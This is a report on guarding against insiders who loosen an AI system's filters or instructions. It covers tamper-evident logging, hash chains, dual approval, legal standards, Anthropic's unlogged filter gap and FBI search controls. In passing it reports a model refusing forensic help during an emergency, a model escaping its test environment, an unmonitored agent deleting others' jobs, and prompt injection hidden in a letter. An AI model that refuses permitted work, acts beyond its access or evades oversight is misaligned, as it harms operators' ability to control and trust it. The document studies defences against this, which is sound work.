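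Other companies have built similar systems. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) rules out administrative access to users' data even in "break glass" emergencies, though at launch Google published only fingerprints of the software. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the confidentiality guarantee either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable. Exposure needs a working public log, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports doubts about whether Meta has one. In May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found that 30 were still in their starting state and 10 had never been set up. This suggests that outsiders couldn't check Meta's guarantee, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages. Smaller developers can experiment with OpenPCC, an open-source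 framework that InfoQ (2025) mentions.

All these systems protect users' data from the operator. The same technology can also help when an administrator loosens a model's constraints. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a published filter inside isolated hardware, which attached to each answer a signed proof that the filter had processed it. They tried altering the filter, the proof or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Responses took about a third longer, and the server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

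The proof shows that the filter ran, but a filter can run and still miss unsafe material. One of the filters in the experiment caught only 54 per cent of it. At the agency, the proof would expose a missing filter, but it would block unfiltered answers only if the caseworkers' software rejected any answer that arrived without a proof.

Two other designs extend the idea to instructions and permissions. *KNOX* (2026) signs an AI agent's policy together with the inputs that produced it, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design for a public agency that would let an outside auditor confirm which model, scoring rules and prompt produced a particular evaluation, without the agency having to publish the rules. The audit would reveal an administrator who had substituted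 a different prompt, but Bicakci acknowledges that it would not show that the approved prompt was unfair.

### Emergencies, research and faulty constraints

Organisations have good reason not to block everything these methods could block, because a constraint may hinder an emergency response. OffSeq's *The Safety Penalty*, a summary of an analysis by the security group Cisco Talos, reports that when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment in 2026, the main cloud model available for the response refused forensic requests, which caused a delay. Under the American standards that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should likewise weigh the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

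Safety researchers need to weaken constraints too, because they can't measure a filter's effect without turning it off. Constraints can also be wrong. If a careless edit made the agency's assistant refuse to discuss disability benefits, caseworkers would want somebody to fix it right away.

People who can't get a constraint lifted may also switch to another system. A fraud investigator could run an open-weight model on a private laptop, where the agency would have no filter and no log. The Talos analysis suggests hosting models in-house so that organisations control the policies. That might solve the responders' problem, but it would give the agency's 12 administrators control over the filters, which the developer now prevents them from changing.

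The reply is that every exception becomes a route for misuse. Apple makes this argument about emergency access to ordinary cloud services. Even if the rules on who gets such access are excellent, it is exceptionally hard to limit what people do once they have it. An administrator backing up a server during an outage can copy users' data, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic's internal-use flag, which left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months, was also an exception built for a legitimate reason.

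The reply is strongest against open-ended exceptions, such as a remote shell that lets an administrator do nearly anything. A button that only restores yesterday's instructions would fix the disability-benefit problem in seconds and be of little use to an offender. Apple took the same approach when it worked out in advance which measurements its staff would need. But the agency can't build a button for an emergency it didn't foresee, so it will probably still want some broader override. Judged by the four questions, that override is dangerous because it is powerful and quick, and the agency would have to rely on recording its use and reviewing it afterwards.

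### The people who control the next version

Even a perfect block depends on the people who control it. Apple's servers run only software that Apple has signed, so the people who control the signing key decide what the servers do. If a second key protected the first, someone would control that one too. The same would be true of every further key, so purely technical prevention seems impossible.

Google paid the security company NCC Group to examine its cloud AI system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system gives users strong protection against malicious insiders. The design aims to keep data from a rogue administrator, even one who abuses access to any number of internal servers. But Google "as a whole organization" could still extract the data, because it designs the chips and runs the service that decides which servers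 to trust. The reviewers considered this unavoidable for now. In theory, several independent companies could each process a scrambled part of a request, so that none saw the whole. This works for small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

The operator can also change the system's guarantees. Google originally said that Private AI Compute kept users' data only as long as a request needed it. Pogorelec (*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, September 2026) reported that Google planned to add memory on its servers. Google announced the plan openly and says it will protect the data, so this isn't misuse, but it shows that a technical guarantee for the current version may not cover the next.

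Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that some requests would run in Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components that could leak data, the proof of what software is running must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. With this rule, one dishonest chip maker could not fake a server alone. But the rule does not limit Apple itself, which wrote that it "retains complete control over PCC software".

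So an "impossible" change is still possible if enough key holders cooperate, but requiring their cooperation can make misuse much less likely. Suppose each person at the agency has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of being willing to appoint an accomplice as an administrator. If any of 12 people could do it alone, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 11 per cent. If it took two of three key holders, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be about 0.03 per cent. The two would also have to find each other, which would mean taking the risk of sounding out a colleague.

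That calculation assumes the three holders are independent. If the head of digital services can sack the other two, that one person may effectively control all three shares. This is why Forethought wants security that holds against a developer's most senior executives. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that one leader could not remove some, such as government oversight, and that others become harder to remove once they are well established.

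The agency's chain ends with people who work for the developer, which signs each new version of the model and its filters. The agency could set its computers to reject any version that its own auditor had not approved. The developer could then no longer change the constraints alone, but an urgent security fix would also have to wait for the auditor's approval.

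## Recording every constraint change so that the record can be trusted

When an organisation allows a change on condition that people can see it, somebody must later be able to find out exactly what happened. The invented agency can't yet do this for edits to the assistant's instructions, the power its administrators use most, because it keeps no earlier versions. If an administrator told the assistant not to mention a hardship payment and deleted the line a month later, the only record would be the date of the last edit.

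### What an entry should contain

A good log entry lets a stranger reconstruct the change and check the reason for it. The table shows a poor and a good record of the same event, in which an administrator exempts a fraud investigator's account from the profiling filter.

| Field | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | "admin" | A named engineer, at 10:45 on 2 June |
| Who asked for it | Blank | The head of the fraud team |
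| Under whose authority | "Admin rights" | The rule that lets administrators exempt fraud investigators |
| In force before | Blank | Profiling filter on for account 31 |
| In force after | "Filter updated" | Profiling filter off for account 31, nothing else changed |
| For whom | Blank | The investigator who uses account 31 |
| Why | "Operational need" | Fraud case 2291 |
| Until when | Blank | 30 June, when the filter comes back on by itself |
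| Who approved it | Blank | A second named administrator, at 10:42 |

The software should record whatever it can automatically, including the time and the settings before and after the change, because administrators who describe a change in their own words can leave out the part that matters. An edit entered as "corrected a phone number" might also have deleted a sentence about the right to appeal, and a reviewer would need both full texts to notice. If the instructions run to 20,000 characters, 600 complete copies a year take up only about 12 megabytes, or as much as a few photographs.

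Software engineers get this kind of record with little extra work when they keep settings in files under version control, which stores every version with the name of whoever saved it. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review infrastructure changes. The agency could keep its standing instructions the same way.

Only people can supply the reason for a change. "Operational need" is useless as a reason because nobody could show it to be false. "Fraud case 2291" is better because a reviewer can check whether the case exists, whether it was open on 2 June and whether this investigator was working on it. An offender can still invent a case number, but a reviewer can detect this by comparing it with the case files.

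The approval should apply to the exact change in the entry, or an administrator could get approval for one exemption and then make another. The log should also include attempts that the software rejected. These change nothing, but the agency would want to know if someone had tried to exempt their own account.

### Changes made through a shared account or an AI agent

A log entry can't show who made a change if several people use the same login. Suppose the agency's three contractors share one. The log would show only that one of them granted a suspicious exemption, and each could blame the other two. Giving each person a separate login solves this. If an old system allows only one administrator account, the agency can keep the password in software that lends it to one named person at a time and records each loan.

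AI agents are another source of confusion in the record. When an agent makes a change, a reviewer needs the names of both the agent and the person who started it. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy up the filter exemptions, and the agent might remove six and extend two. If it uses the engineer's login, the log will attribute all eight changes to the engineer, who may not know about the two extensions. If it has its own login, the log will list the agent but not the engineer who started it.

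Programs use access tokens, a kind of digital pass, to prove what they are allowed to do. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging these tokens already distinguishes impersonation, where the token names only the person, from delegation, where it also names the program acting for them. If that program calls on another, a delegation token can list the whole chain.

The log also needs the exact command, because the engineer's request doesn't determine it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and extend with written instructions called skills. The paper points out that the same skill can lead an agent to take different actions, depending on the model, the task and what else the agent has just read.

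The text an agent reads may include an attack. Pirch and colleagues tested four of these agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. At the agency, a claimant's letter could contain a sentence that an agent mistook for an order. Anyone reading an entry with only the engineer's name and the exact command would then blame the wrong person. Keeping the conversation that led to the command would clear the engineer. It would also make it harder for an administrator who told an agent to exempt a friend to blame the agent afterwards.

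Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the agent the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every action passes through a layer it doesn't control. They are concerned with break-ins, but the idea also suits record-keeping. If that layer writes the log entries, the agent can't leave anything out. Instructing the agent to log its own changes would be much weaker, because the agent might ignore the instruction.

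Without such a record, an organisation may never learn what an agent was doing. An unmonitored agent deleted other people's jobs from one of Anthropic's clusters, and Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs. But rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

### Hashes and hash chains

Administrators who can make a change can often also edit the log of it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash as the first.

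In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry is only the number of an account that an administrator has exempted. The system computes each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the account number and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. The agency exempts accounts 15, 52, 31 and 66, and account 52 belongs to a friend of the administrator. To hide this, the administrator later changes 52 to 23, a real fraud investigator's account.

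| Entry | Original account | Original hash | Altered account | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 52 | 57 | 23 | 28 |
| 3 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 27 |
| 4 | 66 | 76 | 66 | 55 |

If the administrator changes only the account number, the stored hash of the second entry will still be 57, but anyone who recalculates it will get 28 and know that something is wrong. A more careful administrator would recalculate the later hashes too. The log would then be consistent and end in 55 instead of 76, so nobody could detect the forgery from the log alone. But the internal auditor would notice the different final hash if they had written down 76 on the day of the fourth entry.

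The toy hash is too weak for real use, because the administrator could also change the third account from 31 to 34, which would bring the third hash back to 30 and make the chain end in 76 again. With SHA-256, the only known way to find such a compensating change is to try possibilities at random, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

### Merkle trees

A chain makes it hard to check a single entry. To prove that the first of 1,000 entries belongs to the log, the agency would have to give the auditor the other 999 to recalculate the rest of the chain. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

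The same toy rule works here, with each account number used as its own hash. Accounts 15 and 52 combine to give 57, because 7 × 15 + 52 is 157. Accounts 31 and 66 combine to give 83. Then 57 and 83 combine to give 82, the root, which summarises the whole log.

To prove that account 31 is in the log, the agency gives the auditor two numbers, 66 and 57. The auditor combines 31 with 66 to get 83, combines 57 with 83 to get 82, and compares the result with the root on file. The auditor can do this without seeing the first two entries. If the administrator had altered the second entry to 23, the root would have been 79 and the comparison would have failed.

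Each level of the tree halves the number of items, so the proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. Ten levels can hold 2^10, or 1,024, entries, so the agency can prove that any entry belongs to a year's log of 1,000 with about 10 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. For a million entries it would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor recorded a root of 57 when the log had two entries. When the log has four, the agency supplies 83, and the auditor checks that 57 and 83 combine to give the new root, 82. A match confirms that the first two entries have not changed.

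### Outside witnesses

All of this depends on a witness, a person or organisation outside the administrators' control that has a copy of the latest root. Witnesses don't need to see the log, because the root is enough to expose a later alteration. Storing one 32-byte root a day takes less than 12 kilobytes a year. In the 1990s the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who had worked out how to timestamp documents with linked hashes, used a newspaper as their witness. Their company printed a summary value each week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. To forge an old entry without being detected, someone would have had to replace the copies of the newspaper in every library.

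The agency might send each new root to its internal auditor, its AI developer and the national audit office. With only one witness, an administrator could keep two versions of the log and show one to the witness and the other to everyone else. Several witnesses would discover this if they compared their roots. Like the holders of a split key, the witnesses should not all answer to the same person.

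If the agency sends the root only at midnight, an administrator can exempt a friend's account at nine in the morning, use it, and delete the entry before anyone outside has a root that includes it. Sending the root after every entry removes this opportunity and isn't much work at 1,000 entries a year.

Witnesses can tell that someone has altered or deleted an entry, but they can't supply the missing text. To recover it, the agency needs a full copy of the log on another system, preferably one that its administrators can't write to.

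### False entries and missing entries

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If an administrator exempts a friend and gives fraud case 2291 as the reason, the hash will prove that the reason hasn't changed since the administrator typed it. To find out whether it was true, someone has to check the case files.

The mathematics can't show that the log is complete either, because a change that nobody entered has no hash. The best protection is to make the entry a condition of the change. The agency's software would send the entry to the log, wait for a receipt, and only then alter the setting. However, a failure of the log would then also prevent urgent repairs. The agency could reduce this risk by letting administrators tighten constraints without a receipt but requiring one before they loosen any.

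*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design for AI agents in which every act must carry an authorisation that a separate checkpoint has verified. Goujon argues that the design itself guarantees this, but only if a correct checkpoint stands on every path by which an agent can act, nobody has stolen the signing keys, and the system carries out the same act it checked. Goujon also wants the log to record every act by an agent, but this is a target for future trials.

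The hardest assumption to meet is that every path to the settings goes through the checkpoint and the log. A forgotten maintenance tool that writes directly to the settings would bypass both. The agency can look for such gaps by applying every logged change, in order, to an old copy of the settings and comparing the result with the settings in force. If the log shows 29 exempt accounts and the system has 30, somebody has made a change without logging it. The agency should run this comparison often, because it will miss any exemption that begins and ends between two runs. The agency can also compare its log with the developer's records of exemptions, which the agency's administrators can't edit.

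### The flag that switched off its own record

The mistaken internal-use flag left Anthropic without a constraint and without a record that it was missing. The company first deployed models with blocking filters against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters were off for all traffic on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

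The flag also stopped the filters' alerts from being recorded. This was an error rather than misuse, as nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone intended it or used the flag to get at a model.

Anthropic could still investigate because the flag did not affect its separate record of the conversations. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human participants had written in those eleven months and pick out harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers in order to test a model. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but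 no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning was that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. The commentator thezvi is less sure, because a would-be attacker might be stuck on a single problem that one answer could solve.

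The review was well suited to finding an ordinary contractor who had asked dangerous questions, but less suited to finding misuse by trusted people. The 92 transcripts that staff read appear to have included none of the 757 from Anthropic's own teams, where a dishonest employee's transcripts would have been. Red-teaming is also good cover for misuse, and a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job because many of the vendors vetted people poorly. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged red-teaming ones, and three of those 378 were real attempts to get help, the chance that the sample missed all three was about 78 per cent. Staff would also have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

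Anthropic also revised its February risk report, published while the filters were still off, and now judges that the risk from its models was low rather than very low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it had missed similar problems. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, because such mistakes often last a long time and apply on a very large scale.

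The case suggests that designers of these systems should give blocking and recording separate switches, so that removing a constraint never removes its record. When the agency exempts a fraud investigator from the profiling filter, the filter should keep running on that account and record every request it would otherwise have blocked. The exemption then produces better evidence than normal use does, and a reviewer can compare each profile with the investigator's cases.

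Recording also needs an off switch, if only for maintenance. Using the switch should alert somebody and create an entry in a separate log that the switch doesn't affect. Anthropic admits there are some simple ways to disable the monitoring of its internal AI use, and thezvi similarly wants any shutdown of that monitoring to set off an unmistakable alarm.

A lack of alerts can itself be a warning sign. Sonnet 5's search found more than 100 high-risk transcripts for each month of the gap, nearly a third of them from red-teaming. The original filters would not have flagged exactly the same transcripts, but a platform that produced no alerts for a month while red-teamers were using it should have looked broken. An end date on the flag would also have helped. If it had expired after three months, someone would have had to decide in August 2025 whether to renew it.

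### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The agency's assistant might fall outside this category if it only did preparatory work for caseworkers, but the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December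 2027 for AI used in benefits and the other areas listed in the Act's third annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act specifies the minimum content of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and its logging articles don't require logs to be tamper-evident. A "substantial modification" is a major event, so an exemption for one account would probably not count as one. The agency could therefore comply with the Act without keeping a proper record of selective removal.

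*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the American standards body NIST, is binding on most US federal systems, and many other organisations use it by choice. Control AC-6(9) requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions, meaning those that ordinary users can't perform, and NIST gives misuse by authorised users as one reason. Control AU-3 lists what each entry must contain, including what happened, when and where it happened, the outcome and who was involved. It has no general requirement for a reason or an end date, though organisations can add their own fields.

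Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records, and the tools that produce them, from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion. Optional additions go further:

- AU-9(2) has the organisation keep the records on a separate system.
- AU-9(3) protects them with cryptography.
- AU-9(4) lets only some of the privileged users manage the logging.
- AU-9(5) requires two people to approve moving or deleting records.

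NIST expects the separate system and the cryptography only for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe damage. Another control, AU-5, requires an alert when logging fails. Anthropic had no such alert. But NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general, so an IT department might not treat editing a sentence in a system prompt as a privileged function. The agency would have to define it as one in its own rules.

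### The cost to privacy

A log of constraint changes intrudes little on privacy, because its 1,000 entries a year are mostly about the work of 12 people who know it exists. The main privacy risk is the field for the reason, where an administrator might write that a named citizen is under investigation for fraud. Entering a case number instead avoids this, provided few people can open the case.

A permanent log is hard to reconcile with people's right under European law to have personal data erased, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. The agency can avoid this problem by keeping the personal details in an ordinary database and putting only their hash in the log. It can then delete the details and leave the hash. Anyone could identify a caseworker from a plain hash by hashing all 400 caseworkers' account numbers and finding the match, so the software should add a long random number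 to the details before hashing them, and delete that number when it deletes the details. An offender might try to use erasure to destroy evidence, so each erasure needs its own log entry and approval.

Recording what people type into the system is much riskier than recording constraint changes, because caseworkers' conversations with the assistant include claimants' illnesses, debts and family troubles. The archive could also be misused. The head of digital services could search it for a journalist's name to find out which caseworkers had been talking to that journalist. The agency should therefore include access to the conversations in its inventory of powers and record that access in the log.

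Yet the conversations let Anthropic investigate the missing filters. rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data it had promised customers it would not keep. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and that it has caught several cases of someone using a compromised account or key against the customer it belonged to. These are good reasons, but the customers lose a protection they had chosen, and rud.is expects some in highly regulated industries to leave. Even 30 days is short for finding an error. If Anthropic had kept its contractors' conversations for only that long, it could have reviewed about one month of the eleven, and if it had kept them for the AI Act's six months, just over half.

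Apple instead designed its cloud servers to keep no user data. Outsiders can still check the constraints, but if one fails, nobody can find out afterwards what people did while it wasn't working.

The agency could keep the log of changes for ten years, ordinary conversations for the six months that the Act may require, and conversations from accounts with a lifted constraint for two or three years. It would then delete most claimants' details fairly soon, and the records it kept longest would concern the few dozen accounts whose users can do the most harm.

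## Adding friction to high-risk actions

Adding friction means requiring an administrator to spend extra time or effort, or give an explanation, before taking an action that remains possible. It applies before a change takes effect, whereas a log can only show the agency what an administrator has already done. The agency should reserve friction for the 50 high-risk changes, where an extra 20 minutes of somebody's time on each would add up to about 17 hours a year. Adding 20 minutes to all 1,000 changes would take 333 hours, mostly for things like corrected phone numbers, and the administrators would soon learn to click through without thinking.

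### What friction costs honest and dishonest operators

Friction is worth adding when it hinders a dishonest administrator much more than an honest one. The five common forms differ a good deal in how well they do this.

| Form | Honest administrator | Dishonest administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | Copies out a case number | Has to put a checkable lie on record |
| Delay before the change takes effect | Waits, perhaps while work piles up | Waits too, while colleagues have time to object |
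| Access that expires | Has to renew it if a case runs long | Has to misuse it soon or ask again |
| Dual authorisation | Explains the request to a colleague | Has to deceive a colleague or recruit one |
| Emergency override with later review | Acts at once and explains afterwards | Acts at once, but needs an emergency that a reviewer will believe |

Requiring a written justification does little to deter administrators who are willing to lie unless somebody later checks it against the case files. It does more to prevent carelessness, because people who have to write down why they need something sometimes realise that they don't. A menu of ready-made reasons loses most of this benefit, since both careless and dishonest administrators can pick "fraud investigation" without having to think of a reason.

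Delaying high-risk actions mainly deters impulsive misuse. An administrator who has just quarrelled with a former partner may decide by the next morning not to misuse the system, but someone who has planned the misuse for weeks will submit the request a day early. The delay also helps if colleagues hear about the pending request and can object to it.

Expiry limits how much unneeded access builds up. If the agency grants 30 exemptions a year and each lasts 30 days, two or three accounts will be exempt at any one time, instead of the 90 there would be after three years without end dates. Expiry can't stop an administrator who needs only an hour to misuse an exemption, but it removes the forgotten exemption that a contractor could still use after moving to another client.

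### The arithmetic of approval

Under dual authorisation, a specified action takes effect only when two authorised people approve it. How much misuse this stops depends on how often approvers let bad requests through. Suppose, hypothetically, that each approver wrongly passes 30 per cent of abusive requests because the stated reason sounds plausible or the approver is busy. If the two judge independently, only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) of abusive requests get through, because both approvers have to make the mistake.

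Approvers are not always independent, though. Suppose that in 20 per cent of cases none of them really judges the request, because they defer to the head of digital services, trust a friend, or are part of the scheme. All of those requests get through. If each approver independently passes 30 per cent of the remaining requests, the total approved with one approver is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent. With two it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09, or about 27 per cent.

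| Approvers | Always independent | All defer or collude in 5% of cases | All defer or collude in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 20% |

In the last column, going from two approvers to five reduces the share of abuse that gets through from 27 to 20 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below 20. Keeping two approvers but cutting deference to 5 per cent of cases reduces it to 14 per cent. Making approvers more independent therefore helps more than adding approvers. Extra approvers also block more legitimate requests. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, two approvers will block about 10 per cent between them, and five about 23 per cent.

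The name "dual authorisation" can also be misleading. If the requester counts as one of the two people, only one person checks the request, and the first row of the table applies.

The agency's administrators all answer to the head of digital services, so they are most likely to defer when the request comes from the head. An internal auditor would defer less often but might know less about fraud work. If the auditor deferred in 5 per cent of cases and missed 40 per cent of the remaining abuse, 43 per cent would get through, which is hardly better than the 44 per cent for a single administrator. Using one administrator and one auditor would work better. If their failures were independent, about 19 per cent of abuse would get through (0.44 × 0.43), compared with 27 per cent for two administrators.

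It also matters who picks the approver. Suppose one of an administrator's 11 colleagues would approve anything as a favour. An administrator who can choose the approver will pick that colleague every time. If the software chooses at random, the chance of getting that colleague is one in 11.

### What AI developers and standards require

The approval rules that AI developers describe mostly concern model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) went further and recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already worked this way and that even young AI companies could do the same.

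Two years later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said its two-person system for temporary access to the weights was already in operation. A second person must authorise each request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. By the arithmetic above, this counts as one independent check. For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and names a team responsible for the most critical parts.

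The same document covers exemptions from the filters, which are closer to the agency's problem. Anthropic checks that the customer is a legitimate organisation with basic security and a record of following the rules, but the document does not mention that a second employee must approve the exemption. The company also planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls, so some employees or systems were evidently still going round them.

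NIST leaves each organisation to decide which actions need dual authorisation, and suggests rotating the duty so that two people have less chance to collude. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues emphasise dual authorisation for operations on the most capable models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. They consider the second person especially important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can.

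As with logging, the organisation itself would have to add prompt edits and filter exemptions to the list. It would also need software to enforce the rule, or somebody could get round it, as happened at xAI.

Researchers have a fair objection to approvals, because their work routinely involves weakening constraints. If 100 researchers each needed a helpful-only model twice a week, approving every use would mean about 10,400 decisions a year, and few approvers would read every request carefully. Approving each researcher's project for a month at a time would cut the number to 1,200. But a researcher could then misuse the model for up to a month on one approval, so the organisation would have to rely more on its logs.

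AI can also save effort by doing some of the reading. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but two copies of the same model would probably miss the same things, so they shouldn't count as two independent approvers.

### The FBI's searches of surveillance data

The FBI has tried most of these forms of friction on a large scale. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or phone number. With limited exceptions, they may do so only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence. Like the agency's administrators, they have legitimate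 access but may use it only for certain purposes.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, lists improper FBI searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The department's lawyers thought many improper searches came from misunderstanding the rules, so the case is better evidence about careless use than about deliberate misuse.

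The FBI changed its procedures repeatedly, and the number of recorded searches for Americans fell.

| Year to November | Recorded searches | Main changes that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None (since 2019, staff had picked a reason from a menu or typed one) |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless staff ask for it; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; staff must type their reasons |
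| 2022 | 119,383 | The deputy director approves searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff type the reason before searching; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer approves every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI starts recording searches made through an overlooked filter |

Compliance improved as well. In 2021, about 9.4 per cent of the searches that the department's lawyers reviewed failed the main legal test. The figure fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and to under 1 per cent in the year to April 2025, when the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found 68 failures. Thirty-seven of these were typing errors, and in 18 the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

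#### Why the number fell

The largest fall in searches, after 2021, probably had little to do with deterrence. The FBI's systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and many staff didn't realise they were searching it. In mid-2021 the FBI made users opt in instead. Searches of the data dropped immediately, and the court that oversees the programme saw no other apparent explanation. The extra click prevented many accidental searches, but it wouldn't stop someone who intended to misuse the data.

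The starting point, 2021, was also unusually high, because a single investigation into foreign hackers produced most of that year's increase. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was 86 per cent, compared with 96 per cent from 2021 to 2022.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, written by critics of the programme, reports that the FBI used to count every search but now counts each search term only once. The critics' figures of up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022 are probably the older count of the same activity. Comparing a figure from the old method with one from the new exaggerates the drop, but the number fell by more than 90 per cent between those years by either method.

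The drop in 2024 is harder to explain. It coincided with the rule that a lawyer must approve every search for an American, but in the same year Congress banned most searches that looked only for evidence of a crime. Many searches find nothing, which gives staff another reason not to fill in the form. According to the news site The Record, only 38 per cent returned anything in 2024, and 28 per cent in 2025.

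Some staff may have become afraid to search. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues were tired of audits and talked of "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for improper searches. But none of the witnesses who ran searches themselves admitted to being reluctant, and nobody had properly analysed the causes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) attributes the low number of searches largely to the new controls and to individual caution.

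Caution can stop proper searches as well as improper ones. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a legal blog post in favour of renewing the programme, the federal privacy board inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones. The number of searches can't show which kind agents avoided, because it covers only the searches they ran.

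Friction can also reassure honest staff. One FBI field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search of this data since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its lawyers didn't find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having "top cover" if anyone later questioned a search. The agency's administrators might welcome needing a second person's approval for the same reason, particularly when the request comes from their boss.

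#### Workarounds and uncounted searches

The FBI's system originally let staff run a search and asked for a written reason only before showing the results. Reviewers found that some staff were using workarounds to read the results without giving a reason. In September 2023 the FBI closed this gap by asking for the reason before the search. The agency should likewise ask for a reason before it lifts a filter.

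A larger gap came to light in August 2024. A filter in the FBI's main system let staff choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a surveillance target, and then read those people's communications. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that this amounted to a new search. But the system hadn't treated it as one, so it had not required approval or a reason, and had kept no record. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and brought it back later that year with the usual prompts and records.

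The lawyers thought most of these searches would have passed the legal test, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search, but without records they couldn't check. Nothing published shows that staff used the filter to avoid the new rules, and The Volokh Conspiracy treats the matter as a dispute over what counts as a search. Even so, the totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, as Just Security argues, and the compliance rates cover only recorded searches.

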